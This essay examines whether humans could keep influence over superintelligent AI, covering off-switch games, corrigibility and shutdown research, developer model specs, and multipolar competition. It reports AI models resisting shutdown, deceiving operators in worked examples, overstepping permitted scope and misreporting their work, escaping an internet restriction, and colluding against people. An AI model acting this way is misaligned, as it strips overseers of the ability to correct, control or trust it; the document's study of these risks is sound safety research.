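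The limit might hardly affect people for several centuries. They could also use the energy to extend their own minds. With today's chips, it would power about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for each person, at least 75 times the estimates for a human brain. But whoever had the rest of the Sun's light would have about two billion times as much energy as everyone else combined.

The limit would eventually affect their private lives. If the population grew by 1% a year, energy per person would fall back to today's level after about 900 years. The settlement would then have to limit births or let people become poorer. Parliament could choose between these policies, but it couldn't avoid the problem by finding new land or new sources of energy, as people have sometimes done.

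By Bostrom's standard, the settlement could be an excellent place to live. Its people would have art, games, friendships and families. Governing themselves might even be an important task that no machine could take over. If people value self-government, a machine that governed for them would deprive them of it, however wise its decisions were.

Under Pettit's standard, the answer depends on who could change the allotment. If the superintelligence could reduce it at will, the people would be like the slave with the kindly master. Parliament might quietly drop a research programme because the superintelligence might dislike it, even though nobody had made a threat. After a few generations, politicians might do this out of habit. The settlement would still formally govern itself, but its laws would partly reflect guesses about what the superintelligence would tolerate.

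One could object that this standard is too strict, since the army of any democracy could overthrow its government, yet few people conclude that its citizens are unfree. But soldiers need one another's cooperation to seize power, and many would refuse or fear punishment if they failed. A single superintelligence that controlled the energy supply might need nobody's help.

The case would change if something reliably stopped the superintelligence from changing the allotment, such as rivals that would punish it or a design that made it defer to the settlement's rights. The allotment would then limit people more like the size of an island does. On Pettit's account, natural limits reduce what a free person can do but don't put her under anybody's power. This limit isn't quite natural, because somebody set it without asking the people who live under it. But if no one could use it against them, they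 would have little reason to flatter anybody.

That second settlement would resemble a very small country. San Marino has about 34,000 people, lies entirely inside Italy and gets nearly all its electricity from there. Its citizens have almost no effect on world affairs, yet it would be strange to call their elections meaningless. But a Sammarinese who wants more influence can move to Italy, start a company there or try to persuade Italians, while people in the settlement couldn't join the superintelligences and might be unable to persuade them.

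So the second settlement would give people a meaningful say over their own lives and their society. They would also have some flexible influence, because they could decide later how to use their energy. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, they could revise the arrangements for the AIs they ran themselves but not for the ones that ran everything else. They would have no say over the rest of the solar system. People who think humanity has a claim to help decide what happens there would lose most of what they care about, while people who mainly want to govern themselves would lose much less.

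A superintelligence that cared only slightly about people would have reason to keep them only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, which would be worse for them than either settlement. Greenblatt guesses that this might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving Earth would take less than a billionth. Nesov likewise suggests that superintelligences might make humanity harmless by giving it no direct access to the physical world. Uploads could live in great comfort and elect a parliament, but whoever ran their computers could pause the uploads, edit their memories or change what they wanted, possibly without their ever finding out.

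## Superintelligences could be built to defer to people

If a superintelligence's builders made it defer to people, people could keep influence over it even if nobody could force it to obey. Deference means letting a human decision stand when the system could override it. Trade or legal rights might lead to similar restraint, but trade would work only while people had something to offer, and rights only while somebody could enforce them. Deference built into the system could last after both of those conditions ended. It could also give people influence over how the superintelligence used the whole supply of compute and energy, not just control of a fixed share.

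### Three reasons to defer

Suppose a town votes to keep a valley as a park. A superintelligence could cover the valley with solar panels, and it has good evidence that the residents would be happier with the cheap electricity. It might still defer to the vote because it values people governing themselves, even when it thinks their choice is unwise. It might want to give the residents what they want but be unsure what that is, and so treat the vote as evidence. Or its training might have made it accept correction from people, whatever it thinks of their reasons.

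The table shows what each system would do if it became nearly certain that the residents were wrong and nobody could stop it.

| Why the system defers | What it does when it knows better | What could end its deference |
|---|---|---|
| It values human self-government | Argues for the panels, then accepts the vote | A question on which deferring means giving up more than it thinks self-government is worth |
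| It is unsure what people want | Builds the panels | Learning enough to trust its own estimate more than the vote |
| Its training made it accept correction | Leaves the valley alone | Training that only taught it to obey while it was weak, or later changes to its own design |

A system that defers to people because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns more. One that values people's self-government could keep deferring, but if it values this only slightly, it might leave them all of Earth and still overrule them about how to use the rest of the Sun's energy. A system trained to accept people's decisions could also keep deferring, provided the training had really produced that acceptance.

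### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine that is unsure what a person wants would let her switch it off. A robot considering an action has three options. It can bypass the person and act at once; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know whether the action would be good for her.

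Say the action is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the robot thinks it is good with probability p. Whichever it is, she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Then:

Value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

If the robot acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should defer to the human only if her probability of being wrong, e, is less than 1 − p.

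| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Value of deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 60% confident in an action should defer to a human unless the human errs more than 40% of the time. At 99% confidence, it should act without deferring if the human errs more than 1% of the time, and few people err less often than that on difficult questions.

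The general version allows the action to have any value U to the human, and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is what it expects from the better of acting and switching itself off. If the human never errs, Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information. If the robot is already certain, her decision tells it nothing, and it defers only if she never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human who communicates her preferences imperfectly, since the robot then leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

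Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car needs no help deciding what to do and the toddler is unlikely to notice a real problem or respond to it well. A superintelligence might see every adult in the same way, which is a problem for people who hope to keep a say over it.

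A robot has more reason to defer when a mistake could be disastrous. If the bad outcome were worth −500 instead of −10, a robot with 99% confidence should defer unless the human erred more than about 34% of the time. So even a very confident system could have good reason to let people stop something irreversible, but it would have much less reason to let them choose between two safe ways of using a power station.

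Designers also can't just make the robot very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value for people, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. A company under competitive pressure would therefore have a reason to choose the more confident design.

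### When the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

In the same example, suppose the robot is 60% confident and the human errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If the robot could study her letters and past choices until it erred only 1% of the time, studying and then deciding alone would be worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.01), or 5.9. It would therefore disable the switch while still quite unsure, because it expected to know better later.

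*Problem of fully updated deference* generalises this objection. An AI that is unsure of its proper goal may believe that people know more about that goal than it does. But if their behaviour reveals what they know, the AI can do better by observing them and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. Giving the AI doubts that no observation could settle would not help either. If it could learn nothing about its goal from human behaviour, it could learn nothing from human objections, and it would do whatever seemed best on average across the possible goals.

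Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour and would welcome advice on it. But it has no doubts about the paperclips, so it would take no notice of people who didn't want any. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a grimmer version, in which an AI has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might carefully study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

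In both examples, the designers gave the AI the wrong formula for learning what people want. With the right formula, an AI that had finished learning would arguably do what people wanted, so nobody would need to correct it. That would be enough if the aim were for people to get what they want, but it wouldn't give them a say. A superintelligence that could predict every vote wouldn't need to hold one. People would keep their influence only if they wanted to decide for themselves and the AI gave that enough weight, which is the same as valuing self-government.

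### Accepting correction while pursuing a goal

Designers could instead try to build an AI that accepts correction even when it disagrees. Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If its off switch breaks, it should repair the switch or at least report the problem. Any new AI it builds must also be corrigible.

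These requirements conflict with almost any goal, because an AI usually achieves more if it keeps running. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose an AI expects 100 points for continuing its work and 40 for obeying a shutdown command, and thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving one. If it is honest, it expects 70 points. If deceiving its operators would cut that chance to 10% but reduce the value of continuing to 95 points, it expects 89.5 points from deception, so it deceives them.

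If obeying is worth 160 points, the problem is reversed. Honesty is worth 130 points, but the AI could expect 153.5 by behaving badly enough to raise the chance of shutdown to 90%. It has no reason to interfere only if both outcomes are worth about 100. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too small a reward encourages an AI to prevent shutdown and too large a reward encourages it to cause one.

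A method called utility indifference continually adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the AI values being shut down and staying on equally. Soares and colleagues show that the method fails in two ways. The AI wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that the machines it built also obeyed shutdown commands. It would also act as if nobody would ever press the shutdown button. For example, if it got 10 points when a coin landed heads and none for tails, it would build a small arm to press the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the AI would value the plan at 10 points instead of 5.

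Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory solution. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because an AI with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalties didn't cover.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious aim, an AI with something like humility about its own design. It would accept that its formula for learning what people want might be wrong in a way it couldn't discover by using the formula. Such an AI could keep deferring to people after it had learned everything the formula could teach it, but nobody has specified how to build it.

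### An AI that doesn't mind when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a narrower solution, which is to train an AI to have preferences only between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time. A paperclip-making AI would prefer a one-year run with more paperclips to one with fewer. It would have no preference between any one-year run and any two-year run, however many paperclips each produced, and would choose between them at random.

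This avoids the balancing problem because no improvement to the longer run can make the AI prefer it. Thornley compares the AI to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint gets chocolate chips. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an AI would ignore its effect on how long it runs. It would then give up nothing to avoid shutdown, even if its goals were bad.

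*Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the idea on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on 2,048 prompts rewarded the models for varying the length of run they chose. A separate set of 500 prompts then let them give something up in exchange for a longer run.

In one prompt, a model writing a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown and a 40% chance of a late one. It would score 4 if stopped early and 9 if stopped late, for an average of 6. It can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the effort would reduce the scores to 3 and 8. An AI that wants the highest average would do this, because it would raise the average to 6.5. Thornley's AI would refuse, because its score would be lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

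| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown, before training | After training | Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly generalised to a new kind of choice, but an average probability of 23–30% would be alarming in a superintelligence. The models also only had to choose between written options, which is much easier than recognising every way to influence a real shutdown.

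Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this approach could greatly reduce performance. An AI that chose at random between a short run and a long one would sometimes stop early, however much good it could have done by continuing. Thorstad also doubts that special training is necessary. A dog may want to keep something disgusting it has found but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cared about human preferences could plan to keep working but still stop on request, especially if it took the request as a warning of catastrophe.

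That seems plausible for catastrophes, but it protects people less in ordinary disputes over resources, where a request to stop may show only that somebody wants the electricity for something else.

Even a perfect off switch would give people only a veto. Thornley's proposal doesn't require an AI to accept new goals or repair its safety measures. And if a superintelligence ran the power grid, the water supply and the hospitals, people might not survive switching it off, much as the officials could no longer risk overruling their grid scheduler.

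*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) covers more of what Soares and colleagues asked for by ranking an AI's goals. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, and avoiding large or irreversible effects. The AI's task comes last, with a weight so small that no success at the task could justify disobedience. Because deference doesn't depend on uncertainty, the AI would wait for human approval even if it was sure the human was mistaken.

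Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so an obedient AI can still do harm. His guarantee that people will benefit overall applies only if they reliably switch the AI off whenever they can expect its action to be worse than stopping. People could perhaps do this for an AI that books flights, but a superintelligence's plans might be far too complicated for them to judge.

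All these proposals also need training that produces the intended disposition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's hopeful idea that rewarding deference and penalising resistance could make corrigibility stable. An AI that mostly wanted to remain correctable would help its developers find and fix any ways in which it wasn't correctable. But the training would give the same rewards to an AI that had only learned to look correctable.

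### Whose decision should stand

In *Corrigibility*, only the AI's programmers can correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* models a single human and leaves the effect of adding a second to future work. A superintelligence that deferred perfectly to five engineers, or to the company that employed them, would give everyone else no influence.

Obeying orders is also different from deferring to considered judgements. Suppose a president, frightened by a false alarm, orders a superintelligence to take half the country's electricity for military computers. A system that obeys orders would do it. One that defers to considered judgements might ask her to look at the evidence and consult her ministers first, and would accept the decision they then made.

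This would protect people from hasty orders, but it gives the superintelligence a dangerous amount of discretion, because it could dismiss any decision it disliked as badly considered. It might also skip the meeting and act on its prediction of what the ministers would conclude, so people would again be understood without being asked. To keep their influence, people would need the system to defer to what they actually decided, under procedures fixed in advance. The system would also have to avoid steering them, but steering is hard to define, since a superintelligence might be able to lead people to almost any conclusion by choosing which true facts to mention.

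Deciding together could make people more reliable. If 11 people each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. In the off-switch game, even a robot that is 99% confident should defer to them. In practice, people make many of the same mistakes, especially if they all get their information from the same AI, so the real improvement would be smaller.

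Voting doesn't remove conflicts of interest, however. If a new data centre is worth +10 to its customers and −10 to the people who live next to it, neither group is making an error, and the system can't learn what "the human" wants because the two groups want different things. It needs a rule for weighing their interests. If each of 1,000 residents had a button that vetoed a plan, and pressed it by mistake 1% of the time, a plan that was good for all of them would go ahead about 4 times in 100,000. If only the owner had the button, the neighbours would have no say. Whoever chose the rule would therefore decide much of the allocation before the superintelligence deferred to anyone.

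### What developers ask for and what models do

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (2026) gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction. Anthropic wants this priority to hold whatever Claude's other values are and however confident it is in its own judgement, so the company is aiming more to train Claude to accept oversight than to have it defer out of uncertainty. If people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision processes have the final say.

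Under a 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should not pursue self-preservation, avoidance of shutdown or the accumulation of compute as ends in themselves. OpenAI's own rules take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users' instructions. The spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from what its training achieves.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' values by having them choose between many pairs of hypothetical outcomes and fitting a scale to the answers. On that scale, GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American, and larger models gave lower scores to having their values changed. The answers were fairly consistent, but forced choices between hypothetical outcomes are weak evidence of what a model would do if it controlled real resources.

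In a study that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models would allow themselves to be shut down. They gave the models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

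Thorstad points out that nothing serious was at stake and that the models might have thought the user wanted them to finish the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. So the study is better evidence that models can put a task ahead of an unclear stop request than evidence that they want to survive.

The most recent case concerns models that do long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it behaved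 deceptively more often than the earlier model.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within the permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This looks like a practical example of corrigibility conflicting with goal pursuit, although the tests don't show why the model overstepped.

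The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. Mint reports that in simulations the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers.

People were still able to intervene. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint, but a superintelligence could do a great deal in that time.

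Evidence like this is a weak basis for predicting how a superintelligence would behave. Developers can switch off or retrain today's models, so a model that behaves well might be deferring or might have no better option. It might also recognise that it is being tested. Today's failures to defer are only somewhat more informative. They show that current training doesn't reliably produce deference, but some may happen because a model misunderstands its instructions, which a more capable system would do less often.

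Researchers could better approximate a superintelligence deferring to people by testing AI in fields where it already outperforms most of them. For example, they could let a novice overrule a general AI agent that is strong at chess and manages a chess team, then see whether it accepted her bad decisions or began hiding options to steer her choice. But the researchers would have to be able to stop the experiment, so it couldn't show what the agent would do if nobody could stop it.

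## Whether one superintelligence or several would be better for people

Nobody yet knows how to make sure a superintelligence would defer to people. If one superintelligence controlled everything and did not defer to them, people would have no other system to turn to. If several shared control, people might survive such a failure in one of them, but the systems would also compete, and competition could hurt people even if no system meant them harm.

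### What a single power could guarantee

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It need not be oppressive. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day because it only provided security and a few other basic government services.

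A singleton could end wasteful races. Suppose two superintelligences each spend 40% of their energy on weapons because the other does. Both would be better off if each spent only 5%, but either would risk defeat by cutting back alone. A singleton has no rival to arm against, so it could use nearly all of that energy for something else. Bostrom also mentions a race to colonise space, in which the competitors might use up much of the resources they were racing to get.

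A single superintelligence with no rivals could also keep promises that a competitor might have to break. Suppose a superintelligence has promised never to block Earth's sunlight, while a rival is covering every planet it owns with solar collectors. Keeping the promise makes the first system a little weaker relative to its rival each year, and it may eventually have to choose between breaking the promise and risking its survival. A superintelligence without rivals would never face that choice. But nobody could force it to keep its promise, so people would depend entirely on its own reasons for doing so.

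If there were only one superintelligence, people might depend on whoever gave it orders. Bostrom hopes that a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, could prevent extreme inequality. But he notes that a state or small group with a decisive technological lead could take what it wanted and become a singleton itself.

Bostrom thinks civilisation will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because people have already gone from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. With good enough surveillance, a singleton might last forever, along with any mistake in its goals.

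### What people could gain from rivals

When a country is badly run, some of its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom observes that none of this would help under a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries. All the eggs would be in one basket. (A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its domain for this reason.)

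If there were several superintelligences, a town that disliked how one ran its power grid might be able to switch to another. Weak countries have sometimes benefited from similar rivalries between powerful ones. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which paid for much of it.

Even a small share of resources can be valuable to evenly matched rivals. If two superintelligences each controlled 49.5% of all resources and people controlled 1%, either system could get a majority by winning people over, so both would have reason to make them offers. If the systems had 60% and 39%, neither would gain much from people's 1%. People could therefore lose this influence within a year if one rival outgrew the other. They would also lose it if a rival could seize their 1%.

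Having several systems also protects people against a single failure, although it makes it more likely that at least one system fails. If each of five systems had an independent 10% chance of turning against people, the chance that all of them would turn is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one would is 41%. So five would be much safer than one if the loyal systems could contain a rogue, but much more dangerous if a single rogue could cause a catastrophe, perhaps with an engineered disease. The failures also might not be independent. If five companies trained their systems in similar ways, the same hidden flaw could turn all five at once.

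### How competition could drive incomes down

Competition can make people poor even without violence. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, covers his account of a multipolar world with cheap machine workers, little regulation and secure property. In that world, wages may fall below what a person needs to live, and practically all income goes to the owners of capital, as Trammell and Patel also expect. People who own nothing then rely on charity or redistribution.

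Population growth could make redistribution fail. Human populations take decades to double, but a program can copy itself almost at once. Suppose a city divides a gigawatt equally among its 100,000 residents, human and machine, so that each gets 10 kilowatts. If the machines copied themselves fast enough to double the population every month, each resident's share would fall to about 2.4 watts after a year, far less than the 100 watts a human body needs. Bostrom would avoid this by requiring whoever creates a new mind to provide for it out of their own resources.

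Copying digital minds would also threaten elections. A commenter on the summary notes that many people want everybody to have a vote, nearly everybody to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. It would be hard to keep all three if somebody with money could make new voters. A digital mind running at 10¹⁶ operations a second would use three kilowatts on today's chips, so only about 100 megawatts would be needed to run as many digital minds as San Marino has people.

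Hanson describes a world where most of this has happened. His book *The Age of Em* is about uploads, which he calls ems, and assumes they are the first cheap AI to match human abilities. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says the uploads' wages would barely cover the cost of running them. All humans would have to retire, but as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees that humans would be rich, because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots as well as their own labour.

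It is unclear how long people could live on this property. Hanson says the uploads would leave most of Earth to humans "at least for a while", and that the whole era might be over in a year or two. A typical upload would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so to last two years, the humans' property would have to survive what most of the population would experience as two thousand. Hanson advises people to secure assets or insurance in advance, which is sensible but does little for those who can't afford either.

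### Keeping 99%

People might keep their share if they could compete as well as anyone else. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying, holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Under this assumption, if people start with 99% of resources and their aligned AIs are as capable as any rival, they should end up with about 99%.

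Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* gives the mathematical argument behind this. Each of *n* players chooses an action and then receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on what everybody does, not on who the player is. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total if it knows the other side's strategy.

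Suppose there are 100 equally rich companies, each run by an equally capable AI. Ninety-nine work for people and one works for itself. If the rogue company has a clever plan for taking over the asteroid belt, each of the others can adopt the same plan, making its own random choices if the plan involves any. Since the game is symmetric, each company can then expect a 1% share, and people can expect to keep 99%.

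Taylor argues that the majority doesn't need to act in secret as a single body, even though a small group might keep its plans secret more easily than a large one. In the example, each company only has to be able to randomise as well as the rogue does. But the majority still has to know the rogue's strategy and adapt it. A plan that works for a company with a launch site on the equator may be useless to one in Norway, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to copy a strategy from one situation to another.

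The guarantee also gets worse as the human share falls. If people make up 60% of the players, they are guaranteed only 50% of the total. A commenter notes that in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

Below half, there is no general guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everybody picks a number, and the players who picked the most popular number divide the whole prize. If the numbers go up to 1,000, a majority that agrees on one at random will on average get at least 99.9% of the prize, because outsiders have only one chance in a thousand of guessing it. Technical standards that are valuable only because most firms use them are a little like this. If AIs held most of the resources and agreed on standards that people couldn't follow, people could end up with far less than their share of the resources.

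### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano treats strategy-stealing as an approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. Many of them come from the two assumptions in Taylor's proof, that the total is fixed and that all players are alike.

The total is not fixed if a small group can threaten to destroy part of it, and the majority can't copy this strategy. A small group also has less reason to pay for things that benefit everybody. Suppose a system for detecting dangerous viruses costs 2 units and prevents an expected loss of 100, which would be shared in proportion to wealth. A group with 1% of the wealth would have to pay 2 units to avoid losing 1, so it will let the majority pay and spend its own money on growth.

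People are also vulnerable because they have bodies. If a rival AI released a new disease, they would need vaccines, filters and shelters. The AI's computers would need none of these, so people couldn't hurt it by copying the attack. People would have to use resources to stay alive and sane before they could use any to compete.

Goals also differ in how easy they are to pursue. A developer can check every day whether an AI is making money, but it is much harder to check whether it is helping people live lives they will still be glad of in fifty years. Developers might therefore build very good AIs for making money and mediocre ones for helping people live well, even if nearly everyone cared more about living well. Simple goals are also easier for a group to unite around.

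Another problem is that people make mistakes. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues her real interests, especially when unaligned rivals are ready to exploit those mistakes. She may veto a good investment because she doesn't understand it. Christiano replies that she doesn't have to judge each move, because she can tell her AI to acquire flexible influence and keep her in control of it. But Dai finds this much broader than the instructions Christiano had used elsewhere to explain why such an AI would be safe, such as scheduling an appointment.

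Dai seems to have found a difficulty for anyone who relies on both deference and competition. Human checks slow an AI down, and an owner who gives them up can rely only on the AI's loyalty. Christiano also has a simpler worry, that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Agents that want only to expand

Strategy-stealing can fail even if everybody's AI is aligned. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people's values would be a handicap even if AIs did all the work and fighting on people's behalf. He thinks people clearly can't compete as workers in the long run, but AIs could still work for what people care about, as a security guard does for the parent who hires them.

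Carlsmith separates this from ordinary arms races, in which every party would prefer a world with fewer weapons. Better technology may make it easier for them to reach an agreement, and he is fairly optimistic that they would. But some agents might not want one. He imagines agents with "locust-like" values, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Unlike these agents, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have reason to agree not to waste resources, since it would need them to make paperclips.

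Suppose a fleet could travel slightly faster by burning most of each galaxy it reached. Colonizers that only wanted to spread, like locusts, would do this, but nobody who wanted to live in those galaxies would. A fleet at 99% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy ten million light years away about 100,000 years sooner than one at 98%. The locusts would get there first, and people couldn't copy their strategy without destroying what they were competing for.

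Reaching a galaxy first matters less if a slower fleet can take it later, and speed doesn't help against an owner who is already there and can easily defend it. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that war in space would favour the defender, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this. His surprise is reasonable, because no such war has ever been fought.

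Carlsmith points out that competition pushes agents some way toward becoming locusts whenever those that want power for its own sake outgrow those that want it for something else, even though it may seem unlikely that anybody would build a locust. He doubts that the result would be completely worthless, because locusts would have to be very intelligent, might be conscious, and might form something like an ecosystem. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition. That frightens him, because a power able to prevent anyone anywhere from creating the wrong kind of mind could also prevent many other things.

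In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could provide this restraint. He is concerned with futures that competition brings about even though almost nobody would have chosen them. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Assadi thinks any of three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a large advantage for defenders, which would let each power live as it liked without being conquered.

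He gives no probabilities, but he explains how to use them. Someone who gives each of the three a 60% chance, even if the others fail, should put the chance that all three fail at 6.4%. Of the three, only a world government would have to be a singleton. If defence is easy or agreements hold, people could choose among several powers without being at the mercy of whichever grows fastest.

### Whether rivals would combine against people

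In the eighteenth century, Poland lay between three rivals, Russia, Prussia and Austria. Between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves instead of protecting it from one another.

Several superintelligences might conspire to take what people own, if each gained enough and could trust the others. Suppose an AI would add 1% to its wealth by joining such a plot but would lose 10% if another member exposed it. It should join only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below about 9%. People could improve their odds by rewarding AIs that report plots. But someone has to be able to impose the 10% loss, and if people were too weak to do so, other AIs would have to.

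Better ways of making agreements could help or hurt people. Assadi thinks technology might make it easier for rivals to share information and commit themselves. For example, if AIs could inspect one another's code, two of them might end an arms race because each could see that the other had stopped. They could also form a plot that no member could betray. People can't open their minds for inspection in the same way, so they might be left out of both kinds of agreement.

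Bostrom describes a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. Such a code might protect people if they could meet its requirements, but if only AIs could, it would give each AI a reason to side with the others against people. Bostrom would count a group that coordinated this closely as a singleton, however many AIs it contained, and people would have no more choice than if there were only one AI.

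AIs with similar designs and goals could probably combine most easily. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents acted together without authorisation during a test. They all came from one developer and were far from superintelligent, so the incident is weak evidence about what rival superintelligences would do.

An AI's wants also affect whether it would be tempted to join a plot. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give AIs some of the unintended things they want, if these take few resources to provide and the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. An AI that mainly wanted high scores on its tasks might have little to gain from a plot if it already had them. An AI that wanted all the energy it could get would still be tempted, and people would most need to keep AIs of this kind apart.

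### Daily life in four cases

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, asks whether one machine would dominate the world and, if so, whether it would be benevolent or malevolent. A machine could be dangerous through indifference alone, so the table compares indifference with care. Here, a superintelligence cares if it gives substantial weight to what people want, including their wish to decide things for themselves.

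| | One that cares | Several that care | One that is indifferent | Several that are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to energy | Secure | Secure, with some energy lost to defence | Only what it has no use for | Only what people can buy or protect |
| Choice of rules | Wide, within limits that it sets | Wide, with different limits in different places | None that gets in its way | Little, unless AIs need people's support |
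| Ability to leave | Between communities, but never beyond its reach | From one protector to another | None | Only if another AI will accept them |
| Exposure to conflict | Very low | Low if they cooperate | No wars between AIs, but no protection from this one | High |

Under one caring superintelligence, a nurse's clinic in a coastal town always has power, and when the town votes against a new power station, nobody builds it. She could move to a town with different laws. But if the superintelligence forbade some medical research everywhere because it thought the risks too great, she couldn't go anywhere that allowed it. With several caring superintelligences, she might be able to. She would also have a little more to fear, because even caring superintelligences might fight if, for example, one believed that another was letting its people come to harm.

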